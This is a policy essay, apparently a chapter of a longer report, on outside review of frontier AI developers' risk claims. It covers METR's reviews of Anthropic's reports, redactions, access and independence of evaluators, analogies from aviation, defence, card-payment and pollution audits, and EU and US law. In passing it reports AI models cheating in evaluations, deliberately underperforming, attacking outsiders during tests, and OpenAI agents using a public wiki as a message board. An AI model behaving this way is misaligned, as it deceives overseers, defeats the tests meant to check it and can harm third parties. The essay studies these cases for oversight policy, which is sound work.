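METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports cover misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and the automation of AI research, not cyber-offence. They are still useful here because an outsider checked a developer's argument about risk in detail and published the result.

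In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

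METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report, so METR published its original review alongside an updated one to let readers see the problems it had found before Anthropic fixed them.

A similar counting mistake could easily matter in a cyber test. In an earlier invented trial, 10 of 100 beginners succeeded without a model and 16 of 100 succeeded with it, an uplift of 6 percentage points. Suppose 20 people in the group with the model never finished, and the company counted them as failures. Among those who finished, the success rate would be 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent, and the uplift would be 10 points, exactly the company's threshold. An outsider who saw only the published percentages could not tell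 that dropouts had been counted as failures.

METR found more to disagree with in Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

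METR could also compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

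Anthropic's public statement was not false, and the private report said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have thought the company was well short of two. Developers could make the same choice when a cyber score falls just below a threshold, and only someone who had seen the private figures could point it out.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk in both reviews. Its reviews mainly improved the argument by exposing weak evidence and misleading precision. A cyber evaluation would benefit from similar scrutiny even if the decision to release the model stayed the same.

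### More access, but less to show for it

In a 15 October post announcing METR's employee-like access, Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between what outside evaluators understood about its systems and what it understood itself. It wanted evaluators to have the right expertise, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

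Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before this announcement and did not have the new level of access. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

Evaluators who are allowed to see more cannot always publish more. Three weeks after the announcement, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

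Earlier redactions seem to have mattered much less. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato wrote on METR's behalf that it had left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a detailed public account of how a leading company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which might make AI development more dangerous. But a company could use the same reason to withhold almost any evidence that it was moving too fast, and Anthropic decided for itself what to remove.

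The redactions matter more because the evidence did not point clearly in one direction. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but most of the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

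In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of reliance is a mistake. Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Scientists elsewhere could then form their own opinions, companies could learn from one another's methods, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly.

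She thinks the report on the Hugging Face incident came close to this ideal, although the investigators did not publish their prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

Full publication is harder to defend in cyber-offence, where the evidence may include unpatched zero-days. But a developer could also withhold embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous, and readers would struggle to tell the difference. Evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on permitted reasons for redaction and stating which one applies each time. They could also publish the technical details once the software's maker had fixed the flaw. The number of participants in an uplift trial, or how a company counted its successes, should almost never need to be secret.

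### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn a lot from a developer's staff, who may be reluctant to speak openly if they fear for their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI has made this a practical concern. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A week later, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

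Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides. OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust but did not say exactly what they had done. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

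There is too little public evidence to tell who is right. A company that works with dangerous models needs rules about confidential information, and a well-meaning researcher can break them. But OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to check its account, and Korbak's account is worrying for anyone who wants evaluators to hear from staff directly. Neither OpenAI nor Korbak accuses METR of misconduct.

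The researchers said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that were once normal at OpenAI. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a weak test or an ignored alert. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

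### What government institutes can see and publish

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government institutes, but they also rely on voluntary agreements with developers. A company that disliked a published result could give them less access to its next model or less time to test it.

Both institutes can test models with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. But AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models in its study of cheating, whereas METR's investigators at OpenAI read the raw reasoning of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. So a government body does not automatically see more than a non-profit, and its access can vary from one project to the next.

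Apollo Research (2026) warns that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about whether people can keep control of AI systems. Apollo would benefit from this access, but the gap in AISI's study supports its point.

In practice, AISI has been fairly free to publish. It has named models and reported unflattering results, such as those for Mythos 5. Its main limitation has been timing. For example, its results for GPT-6 Astra were late.

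CAISI has told the public less, and ABC News reported that it had stopped publishing its research by November. Hurel and colleagues note that the government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, with tasks that include looking for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems. Secret results may still help officials, and a developer can act on them before a release, but customers and other evaluators cannot learn from them.

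RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates government access from access for independent evaluators and for security researchers who use models defensively. This distinction is useful because a company could give officials early access to every new model and still refuse everyone else. The government might then be well informed, but the public would have no more reason to trust the company's claims.

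### Making access safer

Developers often have a legitimate security reason for refusing outside evaluators access. Hurel and colleagues tried to work out when that reason is strong and what the two sides could do about it. They held three workshops in late 2025, and 39 experts contributed to the project.

Outside evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send it requests and see its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's raw reasoning, or permission to train it further. White-box access includes the weights and training data. METR's test of Mythos 5.1 went somewhat beyond the black-box level because METR could see the model's reasoning.

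The paper then matches kinds of access to risks such as theft of the model, removal of its safeguards, and theft of passwords. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove protections or plant a backdoor. Ordinary requests carry less risk overall, but a thief could send enough of them to train an imitation of the model. Evaluation results are also among the less dangerous material overall, though the paper rates the risk of accidentally exposing them as high. Such exposure is a particular concern when cyber tests find zero-days.

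Hurel and colleagues recommend measures that match the risk:

- The developer could give evaluators credentials that expire automatically and limit them to what the test requires. It could keep weights inside secure enclaves.
- The two sides could log and review test sessions, train evaluators in security, and check an evaluator's defences before granting access.
- Their contract could require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards, report security breaches, and tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours.

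Most of these measures are ordinary good practice, and they should make it harder for a developer to refuse all outside access on security grounds. But some could make an evaluation less independent. Session logs would let the developer watch the tests, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent. An evaluator that had destroyed its data could not easily defend a disputed result or recheck it a year later. Instead of destroying the data, the two sides could keep an encrypted copy with a trusted third party.

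None of the paper's seven main risk categories covers a tested model attacking outsiders. All seven concern threats to the model or to access to it. The gap became obvious only after the paper's publication in May, when such attacks happened in several evaluations that summer. An agreement based on the paper would need to add containment rules.

Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for access, develop shared security practices, and update both as new threats appear. They concentrate on protecting access and say much less about what evaluators may publish. The project also did not cover access by government regulators. A shared agreement would be much more useful if it also covered publication, because a developer can give evaluators excellent access and still prevent the public from learning much.

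### Who reviews the evaluator

AISI's incident in July showed that independent evaluators can make serious mistakes too. AISI published its own account, but this self-assessment has some of the same weaknesses as a developer's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed both the company's own incidents and AISI's, and said that Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR. The two had signed an agreement by September.

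METR is well qualified for this work, but it lists AISI as a partner and acknowledges receiving access and tokens from Anthropic. It would also need AISI's help to examine AISI's mistakes properly, because Anthropic's records of what the model did don't show why AISI allowed open internet access. The field is so small that a qualified reviewer without such ties may be hard to find.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, takes a much harsher view of METR. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would face conflict-of-interest rules, and that free tokens compromise METR's independence even though it refuses cash. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

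Gyges was writing about Anthropic, but the objections about tokens and consent apply equally to the investigation at OpenAI. The argument about authority is the strongest, because METR cannot compel any company to answer a question. The claim that METR is not meaningfully independent looks less convincing after November, when METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, but one critical report does not show how METR would behave if criticising a company meant losing access.

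Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be fairly cheap and seems worth doing, but an accountant could not judge whether METR had interpreted a transcript correctly. Other researchers need to see the evidence to check that, as Cotra argues. Anthropic's redactions in November therefore made it harder to check METR's work as well as Anthropic's.

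## What other industries show about self-assessment and outside audit

It is hard to tell whether free tokens or friendships make an AI evaluator too lenient, because few independent results exist to compare its findings with. Older industries have better evidence, and both sides of the debate cite it. Brundage and colleagues think that letting companies check their own work has a "checkered track record", but supporters of internal auditing can reply that banks have relied on it for decades.

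### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but lets manufacturers do some of the certification work under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA got help from people who knew the aircraft well, and did not have to hire thousands more engineers.

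The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor caused a software system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down how new it was, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

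An honest and competent inspector could have given MCAS too little attention because Boeing had described it as a minor change. AI developers have similar power when they write their own threat models. An auditor who checked OpenAI's tests only against its three cyber scenarios, for example, would not examine fraud.

Boeing's certification staff were also under pressure. A statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure" from management to make decisions in the company's interest. An outside body could easily put the same question to an AI developer's safety testers every year and publish the percentage who report undue pressure, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

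The 737 MAX is a weaker argument for outside oversight than it first appears, because Boeing already had an outside overseer in the FAA, which had written the rules and could have refused the certificate. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the House committee took as proof that the regulations were flawed. A weak AI safety framework could fail in the same way.

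Delegation also had defenders. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes an expert committee, set up by the Transportation Secretary, which warned that "radical changes" could jeopardise aviation's high level of safety. The FAA is part of the Transportation Department, so the committee was not entirely independent. Still, without a comparison group, the crashes alone cannot show that aircraft would be safer if government staff did all the checking.

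Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in a December 2020 law. The law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, made it illegal for their managers to interfere with that work, and restricted the delegation of work on critical design features. It also created an expert panel to review the system, and three of the panel's experts testified before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against the employees who act for the FAA.

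Something similar might work for AI. A government institute could approve the person who leads a developer's cyber tests, and the developer could need the institute's agreement to dismiss that person. After the dismissals at OpenAI, such protection might reassure staff and outsiders. But the FAA was delegating an authority it already had, and it could take it back or ground the aircraft. No regulator gave AI developers the power to clear their own models, so none can withdraw it. Aircraft inspectors can also check a design against detailed engineering rules based on decades of accident investigations.

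### Defence contractors' cybersecurity

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, requires contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. For years it relied mostly on contractors to score themselves and submit the result, with 110 as the top score.

In July 2019 the US Department of Defense's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently using required protections, such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. That year the department announced a certification scheme. The rule that established it, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), says the aim was to move away from "self-attestation". By then government assessors had examined 357 organisations, but the department expected about 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessment.

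The rule did not abolish self-assessment. It set out four arrangements, and each contract would specify which one applied:

| Arrangement | Security requirements | Who assesses the contractor | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor | Every year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| Level 2, certified | The same 110 | An authorised private firm that the contractor hires | Every three years |
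| Level 3 | 24 more, on top of Level 2 certification | The government | Every three years |

The two versions of Level 2 could have provided excellent evidence, because the requirements are identical and only the assessor differs. But on 13 July 2026, before certification became widespread, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended the certification phase due to begin that November, saying that the costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* adds that the department would not impose new third-party certification requirements during the suspension. For now, contractors at Levels 1 and 2 can generally assess themselves, although the government still inspects some of them.

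According to Troutman (2026), the Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with a third-party assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the firms are otherwise similar, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the higher figure. Most of the remaining cost would persist even if the department abolished certification.

Most of the people arguing about the suspension have money at stake. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Many came from contractors that would have had to pay for certification. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replied that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry.

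Contractors' own doubts are more telling. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessment scores reached a record high in August, but that contractors were unsure the scores were right. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar pattern in two industry surveys. The companies behind the surveys sell security services and benefit from such worries, but a contractor has little reason to invent doubts about its own score, since a false score can get it into legal trouble.

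The outside assessors had problems too. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* (Shaw) describes a 2025 inspector general audit that found the department had not effectively checked whether assessment firms met all the eligibility requirements before authorising them. There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) puts the number at around 100 and quotes experts who wanted thousands. The department had expected 4,452 certification assessments in the scheme's fourth year, or about 45 for each existing assessor.

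The scheme's future is uncertain. In October a government task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most companies surveyed by the security firm Redspin had already obtained Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin carries out these assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed to certification.

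CMMC is a reasonable template for checking the security of AI test environments, where an inspector also has definite things to look for. It is poorly suited to measuring what an AI model can do, because no list of 110 items defines dangerous cyber ability and three years between assessments would be far too long. At the AI Security Institute's revised growth rate, the cyber tasks that the best models can complete would become about 200 times longer in that time.

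AI would need far fewer assessors because it has few leading developers. But the defence scheme shows that a government can announce a requirement for outside assessment years before it has enough assessors or a reliable way to vet them. Companies that object to the cost then have time to get the requirement suspended.

### Card payments

The major card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of security rules for businesses that handle card data. They require more proof of compliance from businesses that process more payments. A merchant with over six million Visa transactions a year needs a full annual assessment, usually by an accredited outside assessor. Visa also accepts an assessment by the merchant's internal auditor if a company officer signs it. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and many must also have an approved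 firm scan their systems for weaknesses every three months. If a small merchant has a breach, a card company can hold it to the strictest assessment requirements.

Basing scrutiny on the number of transactions is a sensible way to use scarce assessors, because that number roughly indicates how much a thief could steal. AI has no equally simple measure. Customer numbers would be a poor guide, since a small company could build a model that is very good at hacking. Capability would be better, but the assessment is meant to measure it. If developers supplied their own estimates, one that underestimated its model would face less scrutiny as a result. An outside body could avoid this by giving every new model the same quick screening test and examining the strongest ones in depth.

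The card companies also have a good reason to make the rules strict, because fraud costs them and their banks money. In AI, the companies that write shared guidance through the Frontier Model Forum would have to follow it themselves, while most victims of a cyberattack would be outside those companies. An industry standard for AI might therefore be much weaker than the one for card payments, even if equally capable people wrote it.

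A company can pass an outside assessment and still be insecure. The American retailer Target received its certification in September 2013, and within months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its systems. One breach is weak evidence of how well the scheme works overall. Comparing large merchants with small ones would not help much either, because they differ in many ways besides who assesses them.

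### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report the results to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

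But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and assigned about half of them at random to the new system for two years:

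| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Independent checks | A sample near the end, without warning and with no effect on pay | A random 20 per cent of readings throughout |

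Staff from engineering colleges did the checks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks.

Under the existing system, the auditors' reports were misleading. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, whereas independent checks found that only 41 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously low. Only 19 per cent of the independent readings were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

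The new system reduced these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the auditors do not seem to have been the problem.

About six months after the final audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The difference partly reflects a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

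The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator cut off a plant's power or ordered it to close, or threatened to, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more to fear than plants only slightly over the limit.

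Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. But auditors began reporting noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonuses started, which suggests the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the checkers might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

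### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

The experiment suggests that using an outside auditor isn't enough to make an audit trustworthy. An AI developer that hires an evaluator has much the same arrangement as the plants under Gujarat's old system. CMMC and PCI DSS share this weakness, because companies choose and pay their own assessors. An evaluator that refuses fees, as METR does, removes only part of the problem, because the developer still controls access to its next model.

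Gujarat's regulator, however, hardly read the audit reports, whereas METR and AISI publish findings under their own names and have reputations to lose. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that reputation may work better in a market with only a few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation alone is not enough without oversight.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder in AI because few organisations can safely test a frontier model's cyber abilities. A regulator could still draw up a list of qualified evaluators and choose one at random for each major release. The evaluator would then have less reason to please the developer, since a favourable report would not help it win the next job.

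Independent checks would be easier to copy. At about 40 major releases a year, the earlier estimate for 12 companies, checking a fifth of them would mean eight repeat evaluations. That might be enough to discourage careless work but not to detect a pattern like the one in Gujarat, where the researchers had more than 500 pairs of readings for the existing system alone. A checker could collect more evidence by repeating a random fifth of the tasks in every evaluation.

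However, Gujarat's checkers had a big advantage, because two people who measure the same chimney properly should get similar readings, whereas two honest cyber testers may get different results. Paying AI evaluators for agreeing with a checker could therefore backfire by encouraging everyone to use the same methods. It would be better to pay the second tester a bonus for demonstrating an ability that the first had missed, provided that someone read the transcript to make sure the model had not cheated.

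Accurate audits also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to punish the worst plants. With a similar reform in AI, the public would learn more about what models can do, but developers might not change what they release unless crossing a threshold had consequences.

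## Which external standards and legal duties exist

No published law or standard states how much help a model may give an attacker. Cyber testers therefore have no equivalent of the legal emissions limit that auditors in Gujarat used to assess plants. As of December 2026, most of developers' legal duties concern what they disclose, and only the European rules do much to let outsiders test a model.

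The existing rules fall into three groups:

- Duties to publish require a company to disclose its safety framework, test results or incidents.
- Duties to admit outsiders require it to let an evaluator test the model or an auditor inspect the company.
- Technical standards specify how to run a test, how to contain the model, or what result is too dangerous.

### What Europe requires on cyber-offence

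The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale risks that come with such models. A Code of Practice sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

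The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four named risks, including cyber-offence. This risk covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers. It therefore includes help that a model gives to human attackers as well as attacks that it carries out alone.

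Signatories must divide the risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the highest the model has reached. If a model had already reached a signatory's top tier, as GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical, the signatory would have to define a higher one. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and may release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

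Each company still chooses its own tiers, and the Code sets no numerical limit on uplift. However, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could object that "reasonably hardened targets" is not a measurable standard. This is an improvement on a purely voluntary framework, under which nobody outside the company can raise such a challenge.

The Code also makes it harder to change a threshold unnoticed. Signatories must record how and why they change their frameworks, much as Stelling and colleagues recommended. They must also send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, though the public may see only a summary.

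The testing rules require testers to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the likely attackers would, and to try to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, testers can have much less time. Irregular usually has two or three days, and METR had ten for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Companies must send the AI Office their results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples could expose a badly broken test but would often miss cheating. If a model cheated in 14 per cent of runs, as GPT-5.4 did in AISI's study, there would be a 47 per cent chance that none of the five showed it. The office can ask for more samples and probably should.

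### When a developer must let outsiders test

The Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. The AI Act itself does not require outside testing.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else about it suggests a material increase in risk. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that releases Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may not need to repeat all the work for Sonnet.

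This is sensible for small models, but a reference model may itself have been exempt from outside testing, although it must usually have gone through the full risk assessment. The Code also lets companies disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk. Five successive models could therefore each score two points higher than the one before, leaving the fifth ten points above the last model an outsider tested. The Code calls for a wide margin for uncertainty, which should limit this drift if the AI Office enforces it.

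The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, so a company should not be able to rely on a saturated one, which would hide the drift completely.

The other exception applies to a developer that searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and doesn't find one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified testers are scarce, companies may be able to use this exception often.

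Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A contracted evaluator that earned much of its income from one company would probably not qualify. METR takes no fees, but its use of free tokens may count as operational dependence.

Evaluators also gain some protections. A developer cannot store or analyse what happens in evaluators' test runs without permission, which addresses one of Brundage and colleagues' main worries. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

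These terms are much better than the veto Anthropic had over METR's October review. But they might not have prevented Anthropic's heavy redactions in November, because the assessment it redacted drew on the company's confidential records as well as on tests of a model.

### The first months of European enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

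The European Union has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

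The Commission still prefers to start with informal technical discussions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

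The next day, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

Unlike METR, the Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Using this power takes skilled staff, but the evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The 12 companies in the earlier example would release about 40 major models a year, so the unit would have less than one employee per release. Lawfare cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff by 2030.

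Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI identified its models in the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have been 25 July, about two weeks after the break-in began. A company with poor monitoring could report much later and still meet the deadline.

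In September, OpenAI publicly confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its obligations. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

### American state laws

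The United States has no equivalent federal law, so the binding rules come mainly from the laws of three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these laws form a national standard in practice, because they are similar and the largest developers operate in all three states. Only California's law was fully in force in December 2026.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) describes four main duties under California's SB 53. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to large developers. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may also pose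 serious risks in future and might then require another law.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm rather than uplift. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct. An early version of Illinois's bill uses the same figures.

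For biological and similar weapons, SB 53's list of conduct includes giving a person expert-level help. For cyberattacks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, it covers a model that acts "without meaningful human intervention". A model that helped a beginner carry out a devastating cyberattack might therefore fall outside the definition if the beginner stayed in charge. SB 53 seems to leave out much of the uplift that developers' own thresholds are meant to catch, although a company can include it in its framework voluntarily.

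The framework duty leaves companies a lot of freedom. According to Wilson Sonsini's summary of one state's law, large developers must describe how they define their thresholds and how they use third parties to assess risk. Having to describe how they use third parties is a much weaker duty than having to use them. A company could comply by publishing a vague threshold and following it.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the company was following the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the California Attorney General's suspicions. An advocacy group may be inclined to stress the law's weaknesses, but this criticism seems right, because none of the four duties requires an outsider to check the company's tests.

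New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Like California's law, it does not require an independent audit of compliance (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

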